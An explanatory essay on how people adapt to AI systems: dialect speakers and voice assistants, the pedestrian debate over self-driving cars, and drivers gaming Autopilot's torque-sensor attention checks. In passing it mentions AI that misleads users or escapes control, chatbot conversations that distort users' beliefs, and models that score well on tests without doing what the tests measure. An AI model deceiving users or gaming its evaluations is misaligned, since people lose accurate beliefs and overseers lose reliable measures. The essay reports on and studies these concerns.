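# How adapting to AI systems changes what people want and expect

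## Two directions of alignment and the ways people adapt

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human goals and values. In most of this work, researchers take what people want as given and adjust the system to fit. Since 2024, a growing group of researchers, many of them in human–computer interaction, has argued that alignment also includes people learning to understand, work with and adjust to AI. They call the combination bidirectional alignment.

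People already adjust to AI systems, whether or not anyone plans it. Speech recognition, which voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa rely on, makes more errors with some dialects of English than with others, and speakers of the dialects it handles worse change how they talk to get it to work. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 such speakers in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire listed the options separately, 71% slowed down, 73% spoke louder and 67% enunciated more. About a quarter of the whole sample imitated the assistant's way of speaking. One Atlanta participant had learned to adjust their dialect for voice recognition and added, "I wish I could just speak normally."

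That participant has learned a useful skill, much as people learn to type. Another person in Atlanta told the researchers, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," which doesn't sound like a skill. Both are examples of adaptation, meaning any lasting change in what a person does, expects or wants that results from living with an AI system. The term doesn't imply that the change is good or bad. The question is which adaptations are learning and which change what the person cares about.

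### What the bidirectional framework covers

*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper first released as a preprint in 2024, gives the fullest statement of the idea. The team searched some 34,000 publications from 2019 to early 2024, kept 411 and sorted them into two categories. "Align AI to humans" covers the familiar work of finding out what people value, building those values into a system's training, and checking the result. "Align humans to AI" means supporting people's "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation" to the technology.

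The team's cognitive side covers AI literacy, training courses, explanations of a system's outputs, the question of when to trust a system, and recalibrating users' mental models, their working pictures of how the system behaves. For instance, if an assistant has a poor record on some kind of task, its users should rely on it less for that task. The behavioural side covers ways of working with AI as an assistant, partner or tutor, along with AI's effects on decisions, creativity, relationships and jobs. It also includes society's responses, such as regulation.

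Much of the list under "Aligning humans to AI" would make users harder to mislead, although the phrase sounds ominous. The problem is that the heading groups help that teachers and designers can give people with effects that AI has on people anyway. A course on spotting a chatbot's errors can be judged by whether it meets its goal, but a shift in social norms after millions of people start using chatbots has no goal to measure it against.

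The team says that human values may change as using AI influences how people think and behave. They cite a study of writers with AI assistance, whose perceptions of writing, behaviour and performance changed, but none of these is a change of values. The team mostly recommends that AI keep up with changing values, with researchers forecasting how values will evolve and preparing systems to adjust. It also names "safeguarding co-adaptation" as a long-term challenge, but there it is concerned with AI systems that mislead people or escape their control, and the remedies it proposes are tools for oversight. The framework contains no test for telling an acceptable change in a user's values from an unacceptable one. This is a serious gap because a system that adapted to every change in its users' values would count as aligned even if it had caused those changes.

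Later work in the same programme has left the gap open. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a workshop at the April 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, still lists as a research question which values should guide the mutual adjustment. *Co-Alignment* (2025) is more technical and does limit change. In its method, a stand-in for a human and an AI system adapt to each other as they work together, within a budget stated in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The pair became 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions, though the experiments used no human subjects. The budget restricts how much someone changes without distinguishing what changes, and a small shift in a person's values could matter more than a complete change in how they phrase requests. The paper leaves the proper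 limits of AI influence on human thinking for wider discussion.

Preventing all change in people's values would not be safe either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations of many users, each paired with a personal assistant that holds a model of its user's values, in environments that change gradually and sometimes abruptly. Strong, static alignment hindered timely adjustment and could lock individuals and whole groups into values that no longer suited their circumstances. The result is suggestive at best, because a simulation's designers can stipulate which values suit which circumstances, while real people disagree about this. But it illustrates why a change of values is not bad in itself.

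### Behaviour, expectation, preference and value

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish four things that can change. The table illustrates each one with an imagined speaker who uses a voice assistant every day.

| What changes | What the term means | The dialect speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | What a person does | Slows down and enunciates when addressing the assistant |
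| Expectation | What a person takes to be normal or likely from a system, another person or themselves | Assumes the assistant will miss the first attempt |
| Attitude or preference | An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular issue or thing; a preference is a ranking of options that shows in what a person chooses or says they would choose | Comes to dislike the sound of the dialect (attitude); picks the adjusted voice even with friends who understand the dialect (preference) |
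| Value | A general aim that a person holds important across situations and uses to settle conflicts between preferences | Comes to rank fitting in above speaking in one's own way, at work, at home and in raising children |

The account of values here follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory Shen's team also adopts. For Schwartz, values apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions or objects. People also rank their values. Almost everyone gives some weight to both conformity and self-direction (independent thought and action), but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. A person's values can therefore change in order of priority without the person gaining or losing any. Schwartz adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when a choice sets one cherished value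 against another. A change in priority could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

Evidence of a change at one level does not establish a change at the next. The dialect survey itself shows behaviour and expectation coming apart. After all that repeating and slowing down, one might guess that the speakers had come to expect little. In fact 81% expected speech recognition to understand them at least three times out of four. (The answers leave it unclear whether people were making a forecast or stating what they felt they were owed, which are rather different things.)

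Behaviour is an equally poor guide to preference. The Atlanta participant who adjusts their dialect would prefer not to, but does it because the system offers no better option. Some changes in behaviour involve no decision. *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, a 2025 paper on synthetic voices, gathers experiments in which people's vocabulary, pitch, loudness and speaking rate moved towards those of a dialogue system, a social robot or a virtual tutor. People also do this with one another, and linguists call it entrainment. A person's pitch can move towards a tutor's even if they don't prefer the tutor's voice to their own.

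The step from preference to value is the one alignment researchers skip most often. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024, chosen largely by citation count. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences in their place. In the usual training method, people compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce the kind of answer people picked. Smart and colleagues trace the practice to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can infer a person's goals from their choices.

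A choice is weak evidence of a person's values because many different values can produce the same choice. A person may pick the shorter of two answers because they value plain speaking or because they are in a hurry. Preferences can also change while values stay the same. If the dialect speaker starts to prefer the adjusted voice after finding that it saves time, they probably wanted to save time all along and have only learned a new way to do it. A value can also weaken for years before the person faces a choice that would reveal the change.

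Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a criterion for disempowerment, which the bidirectional framework lacks. On their account, an interaction with an AI system disempowers a person to the extent that it leaves the person holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acting against their values. Changed behaviour or a lost skill is not enough by itself, so someone who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS has not been disempowered in this sense.

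They give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which corrupts a belief. It might instead pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic need above nature, which corrupts a value judgment. Or the person, short of time, might send in a comment drafted by the chatbot that misstates their view. In that last case, their values are unchanged, but their action doesn't reflect them.

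Sharma and colleagues then used automated classifiers to look for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They detected no distorted value judgments. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence that distortion of values is rare, because a transcript seldom shows what the user valued beforehand. The classifiers also relied on markers such as expressions of regret, but a person whose values had shifted completely would not feel regret.

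To get good evidence of a change in values, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they used a system until well after, ask them about situations unrelated to it, and have them choose between things they care about. They would also need a comparison group, since people's values change for many other reasons.

### Training, nudges and habituation

AI systems, and the people who build or teach them, can cause changes at any of these levels in several ways. One is user training, which deliberately teaches people how to use or behave around an AI system through courses, tutorials or warnings. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) suggests teaching chatbot users to ask for the strongest counterargument to their own position, and to treat repeatedly rephrasing the same question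 as a cue to stop. Psychologists call this kind of teaching boosting. The learner knows that somebody is trying to change how they act, and can ask why or refuse.

A nudge is a feature of an interface, such as a default or a suggestion, that steers choice without removing options. Suppose that a voice assistant, after failing to catch a request, displays three sample commands in standard English. The speaker sees the samples and can ignore them, but does not see why the designers picked those three. The designers may only have wanted fewer errors, and they will have steered people's speech all the same. So a nudge has an author and a purpose, but its effects can run well past the purpose, and the user sees only part of it. (People can also nudge themselves, by arranging their own settings and surroundings, in which case they know exactly what the nudge is for.)

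Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person meets repeatedly, until the person stops noticing or questioning it. It can happen without anyone intending it. A Gulf Coast participant in the dialect survey mentioned almost in passing that they put on their "white voice" for Siri, and said that most things aren't inclusive and that they don't take such matters too deeply. This may well be habituation, but a single interview can't settle it because it doesn't show whether the participant once minded. Of the three routes, habituation is the hardest to recognize in oneself, because people gradually stop noticing what they have adapted to.

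In practice the routes overlap. People soon click past a warning that appears every time they open an app, and they may stop seeing a daily suggestion as a suggestion.

Habituation in particular raises the worry about drift, which Lopez-Lopez and colleagues define as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state that would not typically come about without the outside influence. They distinguish cognitive drift, in beliefs, confidence and what counts as adequate evidence, from behavioural drift, such as handing over more tasks and checking less of the output. Neither category is about values as such. Their paper offers a framework and a research agenda, and its conjectures still need to be tested.

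The usage is looser for values. The Effective Altruism Forum's *value drift* page applies the term to any change in the values of a person or community, including changes for the better. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* (2024) extends it to AI systems and describes the changes as often unintended. Under definitions this broad, growing wiser is a form of value drift. A narrower definition is more useful for judging what AI does to people: value drift is a gradual, mostly unnoticed change in a person's values, driven by something other than the person's own reasons.

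Suppose a dialect speaker comes to believe that fitting in matters more than they used to think. On that definition, they have drifted if the change came from thousands of small corrections made for a machine, without their ever considering the matter, but not if they thought hard about job prospects and decided on it, however sad that decision may be. Afterwards, it might be difficult to tell which happened, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already do, and a speaker who had drifted could sincerely defend their new priorities. Proposed tests of legitimate change therefore go beyond whether the person now approves of the change, and are based either on how it came about or on what it does and whom it serves.

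## Asking pedestrians to change for self-driving cars

The dialect speakers who adjusted their voices for Siri could have stopped using it, at some inconvenience. Pedestrians in a city with self-driving cars can't opt out of dealing with them, even if they have never ridden in one. In 2018 several well-known AI researchers argued publicly over whether pedestrians should change their behaviour to suit the cars.

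### The dispute between Ng and Brooks

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night, away from any crosswalk. According to a preliminary federal report, the car's sensors had detected her, but its software dismissed the detection as a probable false alarm. That July, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose fund invested in the self-driving start-up Drive.AI, told The Verge that the industry should work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", rather than build AI to cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. He told the Los Angeles Times that people had always adjusted to new kinds of transport, learning not to stand in front of trains and to drive carefully around school buses because small children may dart out.

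There is a good case for asking pedestrians to change. Safety depends on what pedestrians do as well as what cars do, and no car can stop instantly for someone who steps out from behind a parked bus. If a small change in walking habits brought safer cars to the roads some years sooner, it could save many lives, including those of pedestrians. This is the best argument for Ng's proposal, though he doesn't spell it out. Maya Pindeus, whose start-up modelled pedestrian behaviour, pointed to public awareness campaigns that Germany and Austria ran in the 1960s after a spate of jaywalking deaths. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, though cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved in that time.

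Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, was appalled by Ng's remarks. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he pretended not to believe that Ng had made them and attributed them to a "Professor Confused". Developers had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths. Brooks objected that if deaths fall because everyone on foot behaves differently, little of the credit belongs to the cars. And if governments can retrain everybody, they could start at once with drunk drivers, to whom he attributed half of the 35,000 annual deaths on US roads. He also expected that pedestrians hit by a car while crossing in the old way would be told it was their own fault.

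Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also studies AI, told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier." He said that if self-driving cars are safe only when kept apart from pedestrians and human drivers, we already have that technology in trains.

The main question is whether careful walking would add to the car's abilities or make up for ones it lacks. The newspaper explained that software was more likely to identify people at crosswalks, where painted lines and stoplights provide context. On that reasoning, a pedestrian who walks to the corner is making up for a weakness in the software. Ng's earlier proposals were easier to accept. They mostly asked institutions to act, according to *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, a post by the robotics writer Brad Templeton on his blog 4brad. Road crews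 would log their work in advance, and police directing traffic would get a more reliable way to signal to cars. Templeton still rejected much of this on practical grounds. A company that relies on changes to the world can operate only where somebody has made them. Uber and Waymo similarly said in 2018 that they aimed to handle the world as it is, without depending on people to change.

### Trains and school buses as precedents

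The railway example shows that a whole population can learn a strict rule about a dangerous machine and be better off for it. But a train can't swerve and needs a long distance to stop, so usually only the person on the track can prevent a collision, whereas a car can brake and steer. The railway rule is also easy to follow because trains stay on their rails, while a car may turn up on any part of any street. Driverless trains are a closer comparison, and they are kept even more separate from people. Brooks noted that they typically run behind glass walls and platform doors, and that where there are no platform doors, staff watch the train's doors. A city that followed this precedent would have to fence off its roads.

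School buses are a worse precedent for Ng, who was asking pedestrians to change their behavior. Around a school bus, the people who adapt are drivers, who control the dangerous machines and slow down to protect children on foot.

Waymo's cars have since had trouble with this rule. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented the cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times in one school year, sometimes while students were getting on or off. Waymo recalled the software. One Texas district asked the company to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation into incidents* (McCarthy, 2025).

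### How jaywalking changed whom the street is for

Jaywalking laws are a closer precedent than either of Ng's, and they complicate his request that people be "lawful". According to the historian Peter Norton, jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because car makers lobbied for it in the 1920s. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how they and their allies campaigned for these laws.

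Around 1910, most Americans, including many motorists, would have agreed that streets were not for fast driving and that anyone who drove faster than older kinds of traffic was solely to blame for the consequences. Children played in the road, and judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians. Then traffic deaths climbed. Well over 210,000 people died during the 1920s, and in cities about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. Many people thought the remedy was to restrain cars. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly.

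The vote frightened the industry into trying to change what people thought streets were for. Rules alone had not worked, since pedestrians ignored painted crosswalks and some women in Kansas City used their parasols against policemen who tried to keep them out of the roadway. Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable among horses but that "conditions have changed!" At a New York safety parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown. Los Angeles adopted strict pedestrian rules in 1925 but delayed enforcing them while radio stations broadcast nightly talks. Police then blew whistles at offenders in front of amused crowds. Other cities copied the Los Angeles rules.

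The industry also tried to influence who was blamed for accidents. Its main trade association gave newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, and sent back its own statistics on who was at fault. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, said before the first forms came in that most would show the pedestrian was at fault. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it was fashionable to blame 70 to 90% of accidents on jaywalking. Norton searched five major newspapers and found the word in 124 articles from 1924, compared with 119 from all the years through 1922.

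The campaign was almost certainly deliberate, judging by the industry's own statements. Its own effect is harder to judge, because the growing number of cars would have scared people out of the road anyway. Norton thinks motorists' most persuasive claim to the street was the physical threat they posed. The Los Angeles code gave pedestrians the right to stop cars at crossings without signals by raising a hand, but they didn't use it because nobody believed the cars would stop.

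Pedestrians' behaviour changed less than the norm did. Most people kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe, regardless of the law, but by 1930 most agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor traffic. Parents in 1930 presumably cared about their children's lives as much as parents in 1910 had, but expectations about who must take care had changed, and so had judgments about who was at fault when a child died. Such a change can seem like common sense within a generation, because people who grow up afterwards have no earlier expectation to compare it with.

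### Who adapted once robotaxis spread

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It had almost 4,000 cars on the road by August 2026 (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). Partly automated cars, by contrast, still need an alert driver.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo estimates that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians through 2025,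 according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

Waymo got these results on ordinary streets, without anything like the campaign of the 1920s. In avoiding collisions, the cars seem to have done most of the adapting, and Ng was too pessimistic about what engineers could achieve without the public's help. Marcus was also too doubtful about the technology. Brooks's point that there are other ways to save lives still has defenders. Before the Institute's study came out, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if the cars proved less dangerous, there were many better ways to prevent fatal crashes.

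Crash rates don't show who adapted, because crashes can be prevented either by cars braking well or by pedestrians keeping well away from them. There is little direct evidence about pedestrians' habits, and most of it comes from surveys and simulations. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. In a French virtual-reality experiment with 60 participants, people hesitated longer before an automated car. But when that car gave way in the near lane, they accepted shorter gaps in the ordinary traffic coming the other way. This last finding is worrying because people who are confident that an automated car will stop may then walk into the path of an ordinary one.

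Displays on the outside of the car may encourage this confidence. In 2018 Drive.AI was testing vehicles with a screen that could show the message "Waiting for you to cross". *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) asked 153 people what they would do when meeting a fully automated car. 41% said they would wait for the car to stop before crossing in front of it if it had no display, compared with 30% if it had one. They were only imagining the crossing, so their answers show a changed expectation at most.

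Some engineers worry that pedestrians will become too bold. If a car always yields, people can learn to walk in front of it every time, and it may never get anywhere. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that doesn't always yield. In their model, a pedestrian and a car approach the same point, and at each step both choose to go fast or slow. Going slow loses time, and if they arrive together, both receive a penalty, also measured in seconds. Working backwards from the meeting point gives each side's best strategy at every distance. Both should become more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to. The car's small chance of not yielding gives the pedestrian a reason to be careful.

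In a test of this, 27 volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrians' yielding followed the predicted pattern fairly closely, and they crossed first in 57% of the conflicts. The best fit implied that they valued avoiding a collision at only three seconds of their time, which makes sense because the vehicle could barely hurt them. The person on board had to make an emergency stop three times, and each time the volunteer was deliberately testing whether that would happen. So the experiment is poor evidence about real streets, and it didn't test whether people grow bolder with experience.

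As a remedy, Soni and Fox suggest that a self-driving car could threaten pedestrians without hitting them, since coming uncomfortably close may be enough. This would still restore a little of the menace that Norton thinks gave motorists control of the streets. The car's movements would also teach pedestrians to change their behavior, without a public request that they could debate or refuse.

Other drivers have adjusted too, though not always kindly. One rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described vehicles cutting in while a robotaxi hesitated, leaving it unable to move. Yet the Institute's full study, *Rise of the machines*, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, so cautious driving does not seem to have surprised the drivers behind.

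### People who are not users

Much of the adapting that people still do never appears in crash statistics. Small reports that Waymo's cars blocked intersections after a fireworks show in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, leaving some people stuck behind them for over three hours. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a paper on robots in public places, uses the term "accommodation work" for what bystanders do in such situations, which includes clearing a space for a machine and coordinating with it in passing.

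Some of the losses are social, because a self-driving car has no driver for pedestrians to make eye contact with or show courtesy to. Brooks had earlier described how people in his part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, look for a driver's acknowledgement before stepping off the kerb and sometimes wave a patient driver through a crowded crossing.

The usual help for people adjusting to AI, such as courses and explanations of a system's outputs, is meant for people who chose to use it, and pedestrians didn't. A company can lose business when riders dislike its service, but not when pedestrians do. Pedestrians benefit if fewer cars hit them, but even if that makes the arrangement fair, they didn't agree to it.

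People who refuse to adapt can also end up worse off. Templeton predicted that passengers annoyed by jaywalkers would send their cars' video to the police, who would eventually identify the worst offenders and issue 50 tickets at once. He disliked that this might lead to a street "that belongs only to the cars". Streetsblog California (2017) described a Carnegie Mellon engineer's bicycle, loaded with equipment that would help nearby cars predict its movements. The engineer hoped a phone could eventually do the same job. If cars came to rely on such signals, a cyclist who didn't send them might be less safe than before.

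A pedestrian can't opt out alone, so any real power to refuse has to be collective. Cincinnati's residents got to vote on speed limiters in 1923, though car interests outspent and defeated them, while the Texas school district could only make a request.

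## Drivers who get used to partial automation

Partly automated cars warn drivers when their sensors suggest that the driver has stopped paying attention. In one month-long study, drivers learned the timing of these warnings and fitted other activities in between them. This happened even though owners of such cars seem well placed to adapt sensibly, since they get these warnings, chose the car and, unlike pedestrians, can switch the automation off.

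### What the car does and what the driver must do

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car behind other vehicles, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to watch for anything the system misses and be ready to take over at once. This is hard because steering and adjusting speed do much to keep a driver alert. Without those tasks, highway driving is dull, and a system that has worked for weeks seems to need little supervision, so drivers monitor it less closely, which researchers call complacency.

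A car can't measure attention directly, so manufacturers measure something that usually goes with it. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3, Autopilot relied on torque (turning force) on the steering wheel. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot didn't yet use it for monitoring. If the sensor registered no force for a while, the display showed a flashing blue light, a small grey icon of hands on a wheel and a message asking for a slight turn of the wheel. This first reminder was silent and lasted up to about 15 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one short tone, then two. In the last step, called a lockout, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive. The sequence could skip steps, and three times it went straight from the silent reminder to the lockout.

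### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people's responses to these warnings change. The team, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT's AgeLab, lent a Model 3 for a month to each of 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. The drivers' average age was 39, and 12 were men. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras then recorded their faces, their hands, the display and the road ahead. Analysts went through the video frame by frame, from 10 seconds before each warning to 10 seconds after.

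The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage. Sixteen reached a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
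| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers became less attentive around silent reminders between the first and last weeks, even though the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The rate of silent reminders rose by 26%, and in video of the periods surrounding them, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares of time spent looking away from both the road and the display, and doing things unrelated to driving, each rose by 9 points. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings in week 1, compared with 43% in week 4. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

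According to the paper's abstract, people learned to respond faster, but the measurements show this less clearly. Silent reminders became almost half a second shorter after the first week. However, in both week 1 and week 4, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back. Perhaps the reminders became shorter because drivers got better at finding a movement that the sensor would register.

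### Why drivers learned the nudge

Suppose a new driver lets go of the wheel and glances at a phone. The blue light flashes, the driver turns the wheel slightly, and the light goes out. The sensor registers only the turn, so the light goes out even if the driver is still looking at the phone. This immediate reward teaches the driver to nudge the wheel whenever the light flashes, and it flashes every few miles, which gives the driver plenty of practice.

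Drivers would also have learned the same thing from the sensor's mistakes. In 52% of the silent reminders for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already touching the wheel, apparently without turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. A driver who gets a reminder while watching the road with a hand on the wheel could reasonably conclude that the light is about the wheel rather than attention.

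Drivers also learn how much inattention the system allows. A silent reminder has almost no consequences, while a lockout disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The easiest way to keep doing something else is therefore to wait for the blue light and nudge the wheel. This strategy would produce more silent reminders and fewer escalations, which matches the table, though drivers could adopt it without deciding to. They ended about two-thirds of all warnings by nudging the wheel, including 126 times with a knee or another part of the body, and another 14% by turning a dial on the wheel, which the system also accepted.

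The reminders had little lasting effect on where drivers looked. Drivers spent an estimated 77% of their time looking at the road before a silent reminder and 74% after it. During the reminder the figure fell to 56%, mostly because they looked at the display where it appeared. They spent 26% of their time on activities unrelated to driving before the reminder and 23% after it. Hands-free time fell more, from 48% to 35%. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

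The drivers let fewer warnings escalate, so they had not stopped noticing the blue light, as they would have with habituation in the usual sense. They kept responding to it, but not by checking whether they were watching the road, which was its purpose. A torque sensor can't detect this failure because it registers the same nudge from an attentive driver and a distracted one. AI researchers worry about models that learn to score well on a test without doing what it is meant to measure, and these drivers did much the same with the car's test of attention.

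The threat of a lockout seems to have changed behaviour, since lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. But most of that fall must have come from one driver learning to avoid them. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them tried within two seconds at least once, so the three may not have understood the penalty.

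The team analysed behaviour only around warnings, so it couldn't tell whether drivers were less attentive over whole trips by week 4. The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot, and a month may be too short to show their settled habits. About a third of the silent reminders had no usable record of where drivers were looking, because of darkness, sunglasses or other problems.

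### Distraction in the Volvo study

A second study by the Institute and the AgeLab, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), compared partial automation with ordinary driving. Between 2016 and 2019, the researchers lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. Drivers could use the car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, as they liked. Like Autopilot at the time, it required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and used torque sensors to check that they did.

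Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project without the researchers asking, so the team split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which made the automatic steering cut out less often, and Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings more insistent. The table gives the share of highway driving time that drivers spent doing something else with their hands, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating, or grooming.

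| Group and weeks | Distracted while driving unaided | Distracted with Pilot Assist on | Hours recorded with Pilot Assist on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 drivers), weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers), weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers), weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

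In the first two weeks, Groups A and B were distracted less often with Pilot Assist on than without it, although the overall difference was small enough to be chance. IIHS summarised the result by saying that all three groups were distracted more often with the system, but for Groups A and B that is true only of the second two weeks. The pattern fits the usual account of complacency, in which people supervise a new system carefully, come to trust it and then turn to other things.

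But the evidence from these two groups is thin. Group B's 24.7% comes from 0.6 hours of driving, or about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Almost all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, while their use of phones and screens with Pilot Assist on fell. A few long meals could account for much of the increase. Group A's overall increase with Pilot Assist narrowly missed statistical significance, though its hands-free time rose clearly, from 0.5% to 6.2%. All three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half. If the people who disliked it were the ones who stopped, drivers who trusted it count for more in the later figures.

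Group C provides far more data and shows a different pattern. From the start, its drivers were distracted for almost a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, and that share hardly changed. In the first two weeks, their odds of being distracted were more than twice as high with the system on as when driving unaided. Trust that builds up over weeks does not easily explain this. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that people who do a lot of highway driving, where the system works well, may adapt sooner. The researchers had recruited Group C for its highway mileage.

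The groups were also introduced to Pilot Assist differently. Groups A and B heard mainly about its purpose and limits, while Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it, so Group C may have started out expecting more from the car. The study can't separate the effects of recruitment, introduction and software. It does suggest that automatic steering matters, because drivers' behaviour changed less, and less consistently, over the month when they used adaptive cruise control alone.

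Drivers who allow themselves more distraction because the car is helping are counting on a safety benefit that researchers have not been able to find. Looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). Partial automation could in principle offset some of that risk by keeping the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that these systems prevent crashes. Harkey compared them to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

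### What owners expect, and whether they care less about safety

Many regular users expect these systems to do more than their makers designed them to do. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners, split almost equally among three systems. The survey found that 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2022), by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, describes this as being comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road.

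Using the systems may not have caused these expectations, since people who already believed a car could drive itself may have been more eager to buy one. Marketing probably contributed too. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name Autopilot suggests more than the system can do. The three groups also differed in age and sex. The researchers didn't ask people about their expectations before they bought the car, so they couldn't tell how much those expectations had changed.

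The survey also asked whether things that are unsafe to do with the system off are safe to do with it on. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say yes, and ProPILOT users were the least likely. A driver who says yes and texts only when Super Cruise is on may care about safety as much as ever but be wrong about what the car can do. To show that automation makes people care less about safety, researchers would need to find drivers who understood the risk and accepted more of it than before, or who became more careless in other parts of their lives. Neither field study tested for this.

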